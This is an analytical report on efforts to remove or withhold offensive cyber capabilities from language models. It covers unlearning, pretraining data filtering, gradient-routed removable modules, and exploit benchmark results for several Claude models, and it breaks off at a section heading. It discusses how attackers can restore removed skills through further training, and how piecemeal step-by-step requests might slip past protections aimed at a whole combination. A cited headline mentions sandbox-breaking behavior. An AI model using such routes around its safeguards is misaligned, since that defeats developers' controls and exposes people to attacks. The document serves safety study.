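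CoGFD's loss needs a prompt that expresses the whole combination, and it protects the model's response to each element alone. If someone asks a language model for one step at a time, each request may resemble an element the developer has chosen to protect. Better protection would then make the model answer more reliably. The results of separate programming steps can still add up to a working program, whereas a picture of a child and a separate picture of a glass of wine don't amount to a picture of underage drinking.

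There are also many more ways to describe a sequence. If each of three elements has ten possible wordings, there are 1,000 ways to describe the combination. For a task with 12 steps there are a trillion, even if the order never changes. CoGFD doesn't need to list them all, and it generalized from one description of a theme to 99 others. But those descriptions were short phrases about a visible scene, and GPT-4 could recognize that they meant the same thing. That may be harder with programs, since two of them can do the same harm without sharing any obvious wording.

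Small losses also matter more when a task has many steps. In the test of other pairings, recognition of the retained object fell from 98.8% to 93.7%, which most users of an image generator would hardly notice. If a programming model's reliability fell by the same amount at each step of a legitimate ten-step job, its chance of completing the job would fall from 89% to 52%. A method for removing composite skills therefore has to preserve the component skills more precisely than CoGFD preserved objects and styles.

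The comparison is more favorable if a model does the whole job itself. When someone gives it a single instruction to develop an exploit, the goal and the accumulating steps are all in the model's context, so its behavior could in principle depend on the combination. Training against that combination might stop the model from completing the job unaided. The user would then have to know the stages, request them separately and put the results together, which could be hard for someone with little experience. But such training would be most likely to damage patching, which, like the blue chair, is harmless but closely related to what is being removed.

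## Keeping a skill out during pretraining

A developer can try to stop a model from learning an attack skill, rather than separate the skill from ordinary abilities after training. Data filtering attempts this by leaving documents about the subject out of the training data. Unlike unlearning, it doesn't require finding and undoing what training produced. Strict unlearning aims to match a model trained on filtered data.

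The developer has to choose which documents to leave out before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, and may have to restart pretraining to correct a mistake. As with exact unlearning, even a perfect filter won't keep a skill out if the model can assemble it from the remaining documents.

### Filtering biology out of a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They aimed to keep out the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. They trained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific papers and instructions.

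The first stage of the filter flags documents that contain at least two of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on the target subjects. Unflagged documents go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and keeps those that look harmless. The strong filter skips this stage and discards all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later material. The weak filter does the same for the web text but uses the classifier on the later material, where it discarded only 5.0%. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

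O'Brien and colleagues tested biology knowledge in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice test with four options per question, from which they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, they never showed the model the options together, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Guessing gets about 25% on both.

| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General exam | Average of four general tests |
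|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. They had therefore either learned some of the material or found clues in the answers. Filtering hardly changed general performance. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

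The filtered models also resisted relearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers over 10,000 steps, and report that they withstood over ten times as much of this training as models given the best existing safeguards after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened those safeguards but did not affect the filtered models' biology scores. But the filtered models could still use biothreat information when it appeared in the prompt.

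Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' pretraining tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than compute, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

The result shows that relearning takes a lot of training when the original learning did. A filtered model has to learn the missing subject from scratch, which in biology means learning many separate facts. The parity experiments by Michaud and colleagues suggest that a composite skill may take much less training once a model has the components. If exploit development is similar, a model that had never been trained on text about attacks but could program well might learn the skill from a small amount of material.

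### Knowledge, tendencies and skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which need no particular facts. They also examined a smaller model whose developers had filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After further training on harmful examples, it complied with harmful requests about as readily as an unfiltered model.

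Exploit development doesn't fit neatly into either group. It demands precision, but a model may learn much of what the skill requires from documents about other subjects, as Ruis and colleagues found for simple math. Removing all of those documents could remove much of what teaches a model to program.

Anthropic's experiment also concerned knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, and the models kept their beneficial capabilities. The 33% is the reduction in the models' lead over guessing. On a test with four options, for example, where guessing scores 25%, a fall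 from 34% to 31% would be a reduction of a third, because the lead shrinks from nine points to six.

### Why the successes are in biology

Few groups have published experiments of this kind. Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that academic and nonprofit groups can rarely afford the work, and that companies that can afford it reveal little about their training data (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). The computing contract for the *Deep Ignorance* training runs came to $476,000. In documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in the same article, OpenAI said that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

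Concern about biological weapons explains part of this focus, but biology also suits the method. Its remainder is large because misuse depends on many experimental facts that general skill can't replace. These facts appear in documents that are fairly easy to recognize. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term on their list only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers were in papers on the target subjects. Many names of viruses and laboratory materials meet that threshold.

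Far fewer terms might qualify for a filter's list in cybersecurity, because a report of a flaw, the patch that fixes it and a guide to avoiding similar flaws may use almost the same vocabulary as an account of an attack. Even in biology, the list caught 98% of the target documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. A programming assistant doesn't need the harmless virology papers that such a filter discards, but a security filter with the same error rate could discard a great deal of material on debugging and operating systems.

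None of these experiments tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier with WMDP's collection of hacking documents as examples of text to keep.

How much programming ability a model would lose to a security filter depends on what the filter removes. Leaving out detailed accounts of attacks might do little harm, because they are a small part of what programmers read. But the model could still learn how programs fail from bug reports and patches. Leaving those out too would remove more of the attack skill. It would also remove examples that teach a model to find and fix mistakes.

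A finer filter might preserve more of the useful training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, and reports that this can shape a model's capabilities cheaply and at scale, even with imperfect labels. A developer could in principle use such a filter to keep the ordinary code on a page and drop the passage that explains an attack. This would help less if the ordinary code itself taught the skill.

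### Steering knowledge into removable weights

Filtering depends on labels, and at pretraining scale those labels come from cheap, imperfect tools. *Beyond Data Filtering* warns that labeling errors may become a bigger problem as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example and might acquire a dangerous capability from the few documents a filter misses.

In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing. A gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on a training example. Gradient routing controls which weights each example can change, so that text on an unwanted subject mostly changes a reserved group of weights. The developer deletes that group after training.

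*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a stricter version called selective gradient masking, which sorts the training text into three groups.

| Text | During the model's prediction | During the update |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | All weights take part | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labeled as wanted | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the other weights change |
| Unlabeled | All weights take part | All weights can change |

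The training in the second row teaches the model to handle ordinary text without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does little damage. The training in the third row makes the method useful when labels are missing. Once labeled examples have made the reserved weights good at the unwanted subject, unlabeled examples of it also tend to change those weights more than the rest of the model's weights. Researchers call this absorption.

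The first experiment used stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted ability. When some of the Spanish text was unlabeled, data filtering became much less effective, while selective gradient masking lost effectiveness more slowly. But masking left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

A second experiment removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore normal performance, compared with 13 million after unlearning with RMU. For models trained on filtered data, the attacker needed 85 million or 92 million, depending on whether the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. By this measure, deleting the reserved weights was about as effective as filtering the data, but the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

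### One model with several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends gradient routing to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), changes a part of each layer called the MLP block. GRAM uses a large core module for general abilities and adds a small auxiliary module for each restricted subject. If h is the activity that enters the block, the output with four restricted subjects is

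output = E_core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h)

Each E is a module, and its m is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. The core is always on. To give a user everything except cybersecurity, the developer sets the cybersecurity module's m to 0 and leaves the others at 1. With four modules, one training run provides 16 combinations, whereas filtering would require training a separate model for each combination.

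During training, the subject of each batch of text determines which modules run and which weights change. These are the settings from the main experiment:

| Batch | What runs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core and, with a probability of 20%, one random auxiliary module | Everything that runs |
| Cybersecurity text | The core and the cybersecurity module | The cybersecurity module every time, and the core with a probability of 50% |

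Here, the core includes all the other weights that the subjects share, such as the attention weights. About half of the batches of cybersecurity text therefore change the core. This is a deliberate compromise, because the core also learns general things from that text.

### Reading the compute ratio

GRAM's results use a measure called the compute ratio. It expresses how well a model predicts text on a subject as a share of the training that an ordinary model would need to predict it equally well. The ordinary model, or baseline, trains on all the text, and the researchers fit a curve to its prediction error L after s steps:

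L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

The researchers estimate the constants A, s₀ and α for each subject, then use the curve to find the step at which the baseline had the same error as the model under test.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with an error of 2.50 on cybersecurity papers, while a GRAM model with its cybersecurity module switched off has an error of 2.63. If the baseline reached 2.63 at step 6,000, the compute ratio is 6,000/10,000 = 0.6. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for subjects to keep and 0 for subjects to remove.

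A model with a ratio of 0.6 still predicts security papers as well as an ordinary model that is 60% of the way through training. In this invented example, its error is only about 5% higher than the baseline's. Much of what it needs to predict a security paper, such as grammar and the usual structure of an argument, also appears in other text, so the ratio doesn't measure the share of security knowledge that remains.

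The ratio also shows the trade-off in letting restricted text update the core. In a small experiment on children's stories, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* varied how often text on a restricted topic could change the core. When it never could, the ratios were 0.90 for general stories and 0.69 for removed topics. When it always could, they rose to 0.97 and 0.89. Letting the core learn from restricted text improved the model on general stories, but also on the topics the developer wanted to remove.

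### A cybersecurity module

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights. Its general training text contained 16 billion tokens, about 83% from educational web text, 15% from code and 1% from scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialized or private codebase. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

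GRAM performed about as well as data filtering on general text, the subjects to keep and the subjects to remove, and used a fifth of the computation needed to train five filtered models. Gradually turning one module up from 0 to 1 restored performance on its subject to about the baseline's level without affecting performance on general text.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the researchers then trained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. This largely reversed the effect of an unlearning method applied after pretraining, while GRAM held up about as well as filtering. The attack used only just over 1% as much text on each subject as the baseline had seen, and the researchers expect that more data or computation would partly restore the removed abilities even in a filtered model.

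The experiment also gives some indirect evidence of how much filtering harms other abilities. The five filtered models had an average compute ratio of 0.99 on general text, so removing the restricted text did almost no harm. But in a related experiment with 400 million weights, a model without any of the four subjects had a ratio of only 0.92. When the filter missed half of the restricted text, the ratio was 0.99. The paper suggests that the model had learned things from the restricted text that were useful elsewhere. Neither result shows the effect of removing only the security papers, and because most of the general text wasn't code, the average might not reveal damage to programming ability.

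### When half the labels are missing

The 400-million-weight experiment mainly tested the effect of incomplete labels. The researchers removed the labels from half of the training text. Data filtering had to treat the unlabeled half as general text, so the filtered model learned from any restricted material in that half. GRAM ran and updated every module on the unlabeled text. With all the auxiliary modules switched off, its average compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

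Absorption is the likely explanation, although the paper doesn't test it directly. The result is encouraging for cybersecurity, where a developer could never label every relevant passage. But the experiment hid half of the labels throughout the data, so the unlabeled security papers resembled the labeled ones. A real classifier would tend to miss a particular kind of document, such as bug discussions that look like ordinary maintenance. These resemble general programming text, so the model may store most of what it learns from them in the core.

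### What happens as models grow

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* repeated the comparison with models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. The models kept general abilities and virology and lost the other three subjects. As size increased, the filtered models' ratios for general abilities and virology stayed roughly constant, while their ratio for the removed subjects fell. GRAM followed the same trend. The fixed amount of retraining also restored less of the removed subjects in larger models, though it was a smaller fraction of their original training text.

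The proposed explanation is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text. Larger models also learn details specific to each subject, which a filtered model can't get from the text that remains. The results for the two largest sizes come from single runs, and a change in the training procedure made GRAM's virology score at 5 billion weights unusually high.

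This is good news for removing knowledge, but a falling ratio doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less. Suppose a small baseline has an error of 3.00 on security papers and a small filtered model has 3.10, while a large baseline has 2.50 and a large filtered model has 2.70. On the same kind of curve as in the earlier example, the ratio falls from about 0.72 to 0.46. Yet the large filtered model predicts security papers much better than the small model that was trained on them. For someone worried about what an attacker could do with the model, the filtered model's absolute error matters more than its gap from the baseline.

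### Domain knowledge and practical skill

GRAM's cybersecurity data consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. One of the paper's cybersecurity examples is a sentence defining the success rate of attacks that make a model misclassify its input. With the module switched off, the model got worse at predicting words such as "attack" and "misclassify" in that sentence, but not ordinary words. One would expect this from removing knowledge of a research field. The researchers measured prediction error and did not ask any model to find a flaw, write an exploit or patch a program.

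A model could get much worse at predicting security papers while losing little practical skill. The general text included 2.4 billion tokens of code, 60 times as much as the cybersecurity text, and this code remained in the core's training data throughout. If the ability to develop exploits comes mostly from understanding code, switching off the module would leave most of that ability intact. Models of this size probably couldn't develop exploits even with the module on, so a practical test would need a much larger model.

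Lisp is a closer parallel to a composite skill, because writing it draws on abilities that a model can also learn from other programming languages. But the reported results average Lisp with the other subjects, and they again measure prediction error. A more informative experiment would test whether a model without the Lisp module could still write working Lisp programs, and how many examples it needed to learn.

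*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* acknowledges that no method may be able to cleanly separate a target skill that overlaps substantially with abilities worth keeping. This is compatible with its finding that the gap widens with scale, because the gap can widen for whatever a model learns only from restricted text, such as specialist facts and terminology. When a model can also learn an ability from general text, a larger model will learn more of it there, and filtering may make less difference as models improve. Exploit development probably includes some of both, and the scaling results don't show how much of each.

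Post-training could change the result again. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that had not gone through a separate stage of instruction training, and it is unknown whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation between GRAM's modules. A model that learns little about carrying out attacks during pretraining might still learn to manage long programming tasks afterward, even if its developer leaves attack tasks out of post-training.

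## Attack skills in models not trained on attack tasks

Developers can leave text about attacks in a model's pretraining data but keep attack tasks out of the rest of its training, which costs less than filtering the pretraining data. Anthropic has done this with models that it sells for programming, among other work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training that model on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous one, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists text from the public internet among the training data. It mentions cleaning steps such as removing duplicates but no filter for security text, so Opus 5 was probably trained on a good deal of text about attacks.

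Models not trained on attack tasks provide a natural experiment. If exploit development requires practice at attacks, these models should program well and exploit badly. If it requires only component abilities, the skill should grow as a model becomes a better programmer. The comparison models are Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic (2026) described in April as a striking leap over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, and its successor, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has kept both from general release.

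### An earlier attempt to hold cyber skills back

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that it had tried during training to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than other abilities. On Anthropic's test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.7 produced full exploits in three of 250 trials (1.2%). Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had almost never succeeded in a similar test by Carlini and colleagues. Both models scored so close to zero that any reduction would have been hard to see.

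The results in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 allow another kind of rough check. The table includes the company's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description.

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability index | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 |
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
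| ExploitBench, average capabilities out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| Firefox, full exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate. Between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the index rises by 2.8 points and the odds of a Firefox exploit rise from 0.096 to 2.42, or about 25-fold. Suppose that each point on the index multiplies the odds by the same factor. Opus 4.7 is 1.4 points below Opus 4.8, half the distance between the other two, so its odds should be lower by a factor of √25:

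0.096 / 5 ≈ 0.019, a success rate of about 1.9%

That would be about five exploits in 250 trials, and Opus 4.7 produced three. Chance could easily account for the difference. So Opus 4.7's result is about as close to the index's prediction as it would be if Anthropic had not tried to reduce the skill.

This comparison uses only three models, and there is no strong reason to expect a constant factor. Anthropic also calculated these index values from 11 benchmarks, where it had previously used 25. The comparison would miss any reduction that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 shared. But it does show that exploit development can rise sharply with a small gain in general ability, so a gap of a point or two on the index can look like the presence or absence of a skill.

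### Three tests with different amounts of help

The cyber section of the Opus 5 card covers several tests that measure finding a flaw separately from exploiting it. Anthropic switched off the filters that normally block attack requests for these tests, so the scores reflect what the model can do rather than what the public can get it to do.

OSS-Fuzz gives the model the least help. Anthropic named this internal test after a Google project that checks open-source software for flaws. The model receives a program and a place to feed it input, and has to find a flaw without any hints about where to look, then try to exploit it. The test includes about 830 of these input points from 228 software projects. It has five passing grades, from the lowest for a crash that reveals a flaw to the highest for taking control of what the program does next.

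The Firefox 147 test, named after a version of the browser, starts at a later stage, giving the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. The model judges which of them are useful and tries to turn one into an exploit that reads and copies a secret. Partial control of the program earns half marks. Anthropic runs five trials per group on a part of the browser that lacks some of the usual defenses.

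On ExploitBench, the model receives a flawed program and the patch that fixes it, so it can see where the flaw is. Anthropic ran five ordinary attempts at each of 41 flaws, then five more in which the test software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early, for a total of 410 attempts per model. The averages below are for the second five attempts at each flaw.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
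|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, programs in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control, out of 250 | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits, out of 250 | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, average capabilities out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits, out of 410 | 2 | 99 | 132 |

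Opus 5 roughly equaled Mythos 5 on the early stages of all three tests but produced fewer complete exploits. It produced three quarters as many as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, where the two models' averages were close, 59% as many on Firefox 147, and 31% as many (4 versus 13) on OSS-Fuzz. The gap was widest on OSS-Fuzz, where the model had the least help, but the tests differ in other ways too, and the OSS-Fuzz counts are small enough for luck to matter.

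Anthropic concludes from these results that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at developing exploits. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2026) also treats discovery and exploitation as two capabilities. The Firefox test is weak evidence about discovery, though, because the model receives the crashes at the start. It is better evidence about how well a model can get from partial to full control.

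### Signs that practice matters

Dividing full exploits by cases of at least partial control gives the share that each model carried through to the end.

| Model | At least partial control | Full exploits | Share carried through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 88 | 3 | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 217 | 177 | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

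Opus 5 reached partial control as often as Mythos Preview did, but it finished fewer exploits. The pattern was the same on OSS-Fuzz, where Mythos Preview found a flaw in 76.7% of the programs, slightly fewer than Opus 5, but produced 12 full exploits compared with Opus 5's four.

Weak programming doesn't explain this. On the software engineering test Frontier-Bench, Opus 5 did better than any other model and more than doubled Opus 4.8's score. On CursorBench, another coding test, it came within 0.5% of the best score of Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards for general release. In Anthropic's tests of work on AI systems, Opus 5 made one program run 449 times as fast, compared with 431 for Mythos 5. On a harder version of a task to speed up language model training, it achieved a 14-fold gain, compared with eightfold for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did somewhat better at writing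 a compiler, passing 85.3% of the complex tests, compared with 80.9% for Opus 5.

One would expect equal programming ability and unequal exploitation ability if part of the skill came from practising attacks. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's shortfall in cyber offense partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid training it on attack tasks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that the company presents the gap as deliberate. But Anthropic's statements establish only that it left out this training and that the gap exists. To show that the omission caused the gap, Anthropic would have to train two copies of the same model, one with attack tasks and one without.

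### Growth without practice

Opus 4.8 also had no cyber training, and the gap between it and Opus 5 is much larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Full exploits rose from 22 to 131 on Firefox and from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench. Practice may help, but a model can evidently become good at exploiting these flaws without it. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general capability.

The success rate of a chain of steps is the product of the success rates of each step, so a modest gain at each step would be enough to produce such a jump. Suppose it takes ten equally difficult steps to get from partial to full control of Firefox. Opus 4.8's 13% then corresponds to a success rate of 81% per step, Opus 5's 60% to 95%, and Mythos 5's 98% to 99.8%. On this assumption, Opus 5 would be less than five percentage points behind Mythos 5 at each step. A general programming test might not detect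 such a difference, particularly if it lets the model recover from small mistakes. So the gap could come from differences in how reliable the component abilities are, rather than from a separate skill that Opus 5 lacks.

Tasks other than "cyber tasks" can also teach a model to attack. Ordinary debugging, for example, is practice for most of the early stages of exploit development. Anthropic doesn't say which tasks it counted as cyber tasks. It regards finding bugs in source code as a core part of writing secure software, and it lets all users of Opus 5 do this. If training for ordinary programming included that kind of work, it would largely explain the jump in discovery from 38.5% to 79.4%.

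Opus 5's training data may also have included discussion of the flaws used in the tests. Its knowledge extends to May 2026, the OSS-Fuzz starting points have known crashing inputs, and developers have already fixed the flaws in the other two tests. A later cutoff leaves more time for public discussion of a flaw to enter the training data. If so, part of the improvement over Opus 4.8 came from knowledge of the flaws, learned from unfiltered pretraining text. This probably explains less of the gap with Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, because knowing about the flaws should help a model find them at least as much as it helps the model exploit them.

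### Is Mythos 5 a fair comparison?

The case for a missing ingredient depends on Mythos 5 having had practice that Opus 5 lacked. The cyber section of the Opus 5 card doesn't describe Mythos 5's training. The account of Mythos Preview from Carlini and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, because Anthropic did not explicitly train that model to develop exploits either, yet it finished more Firefox exploits than Opus 5. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports that the model scores only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development, so Mythos Preview already had most of the Mythos models' lead in April.

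These statements can both be true. Mythos Preview could have been trained on other security exercises, such as hacking puzzles, and still be "not explicitly trained to develop exploits", whereas Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks in general out of Opus 5's training. If Mythos Preview did practise on such puzzles, they could have taught it to combine steps. If it didn't, the difference must come from something else, perhaps an ability that programming tests don't measure well.

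Results in biology suggest that the difference may be more general. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model, partly because Opus 5 has important limitations on long, autonomous research tasks. Anthropic doesn't attribute that gap to any training decision in its announcement. If Mythos 5 is better at long, difficult work in several fields, that alone could explain its lead in exploit development.

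The similar discovery scores may also be misleading. Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found flaws in 76.7%, 79.4% and 80% of the OSS-Fuzz programs, which looks like a ceiling, perhaps because the remaining flaws are too hard for any current model to find. If so, discovery scores can't show which strong model is best at finding flaws, while full exploits were still rare enough to separate the models. Finding a flaw and exploiting it could then depend on the same abilities, with exploitation needing more of them.

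### Attacks with many stages

Some tests require a whole attack on a network instead of a single program, so they give more direct evidence on whether a model needs practice at joining steps. CyScenarioBench, from the AI security company Irregular, simulates networks with monitoring software and employees. A model has to choose between branches, obey constraints and recover from errors. On the nine challenges Anthropic used, Opus 4.8 completed 24.4% of attempts, Opus 5 completed 33.7% and Mythos 5 completed 47.0%.

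The increase between the two Opus models is much smaller here than on the exploit tests, although Opus 5 had improved greatly as a programmer. This suggests that coordinating an attack is partly a separate skill. But the average covers only nine challenges, so one or two results can change it a lot. The benchmark also separately tests individual tasks, short sequences and full campaigns. Scores for each level would help show whether a model failed at the steps or at combining them, but Anthropic reports only the overall rate.

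AISI found that Mythos Preview was a step up from previous frontier models. It later got a different result with an early version of Opus 5, which it tested on three simulated networks with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Simulated network | Opus 5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", an office network | Completed 8 of 10 attempts | Comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview |
| "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defenses | Reached step 22 of 23 at best | Both Mythos models reached step 21 at best |
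| "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system | Not completed | Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts |

Opus 5 completed fewer steps of "Doing Life" on average than the Mythos models, although its best attempt got further than any of theirs. On "Cooling Tower", it did better on average than Mythos 5 and worse than Mythos Preview. AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected office networks once they have access.

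These simulations test whether a model can manage a long attack, and leaving out attack tasks made little difference to the results. The simulations contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a model can often make progress by recognizing a common weakness. Developing a new exploit from a crash requires different skills. AISI also notes that its networks are small, nobody responds to detected activity, and the model receives a starting point and an objective. CyScenarioBench includes more resistance, which may be why Mythos 5 kept its lead there. Still, a model doesn't seem to need practice at attacks to complete a long one, at least when nobody is defending the network.

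With two hours allowed per attempt, Opus 5 also came close to Mythos 5's results on ExploitGym, a public benchmark that Anthropic and OpenAI both contributed to. It contains 869 real flaws, and the model receives an input that triggers each one. Anthropic counted an exploit only if it used the intended flaw, but the model that developed the exploit also judged whether it did, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

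### How quickly the gap closed

Opus 5's shortfall, whatever its cause, didn't last long in this line of models. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model equals or exceeds both Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 three weeks before Opus 5.5, and the *System Card* (2026) for that release describes the underlying model as Anthropic's most capable.

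Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the model at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, so its cyber scores are about what its general ability would predict. Those scores would be very strong evidence that general progress can replace practice if Opus 5.5, too, had trained without attack tasks. Anthropic begins its summary of Opus 5's cyber results by saying that it did not specifically train the model for them, but makes no such statement in its summary for Opus 5.5. The omission doesn't show that the policy changed, but without knowing whether Opus 5.5 trained on attack tasks, we can't settle the question from its scores.

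Smaller models of the same generation show how much general ability matters. In a test of multi-stage cyber operations, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of the challenges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 46.1% and Opus 5.5 67.6%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). On known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, which ExploitBench also uses, Haiku 5.5 produced a full exploit in four of 410 runs. Comparisons between models with different training policies have to allow for differences this large, since these three models may have been trained under the same policy.

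In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model led Opus at exploiting flaws and matched it at finding them, but by November its reported lead was in finding them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released that November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (Mediasat, 2026) adds that the two were roughly equal on Anthropic's other cyber evaluations. We would not expect this shift if finding flaws required only programming ability and exploiting them always required special practice. However, the July and November tests were different, and a model may remember some published vulnerabilities from its training.

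### Adding attack training and holding other skills back

OpenAI came closer to the missing experiment, but in the opposite direction. It trained a version of its main model, GPT-6 Astra, to find vulnerabilities, test how attackers could exploit them and help fix them. OpenAI says this version, GPT-6 Cyber, did better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026).

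Because one model is a version of the other, overall ability and pretraining data can't explain the difference as easily as they can for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Excluding refusals also matters, because a model that only became more willing would score higher too. The result supports the idea that practice can improve some part of exploit development, even in an already very capable model. But OpenAI trained the model to find and fix flaws as well as exploit them, so the gain could come from any of the three kinds of training. We also can't tell from this result how much weaker Astra would be if it had trained on no security tasks at all.

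A policy of leaving attack tasks out of training is vulnerable if a later round of training can supply the missing practice, because anyone with the weights and suitable tasks could then do the same. How much protection the policy provides depends on the cost of that later training.

Anthropic tried to hold back a different composite skill in Mythos 5.2. During training, it limited gains in certain research abilities that could speed up AI development, such as making code run faster on AI chips and improving the design of language models. According to Help Net Security, the company says that Mythos 5.2 performed about as well as Opus 5.5 in these areas, and that related abilities such as agentic coding, where a model programs largely on its own, were unaffected.

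These research skills draw heavily on programming and mathematics, so this reported result is close to what a developer would want for exploit development. If the claim is right, Anthropic kept a composite skill from rising along with its components, which it did not do for exploit development between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. But holding a skill at the level of a strong earlier model is much easier than removing it, and Anthropic has an interest in reporting that coding didn't suffer. In a convincing test, outside researchers would have Mythos 5.2 work through the same research problems at length, with every opportunity to combine the programming and mathematical abilities it kept.

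## Rebuilding a removed skill by reasoning

More reasoning time helps a model recover a removed skill only if the model can combine abilities it learned separately. Unlike the small parity networks, a language model can combine them one step at a time in a reasoning trace. Some researchers test whether models combine skills in ways that did not appear in their training data. Others test whether a model retains enough related facts to deduce one that a developer tried to remove.

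### Combinations that training can't have covered

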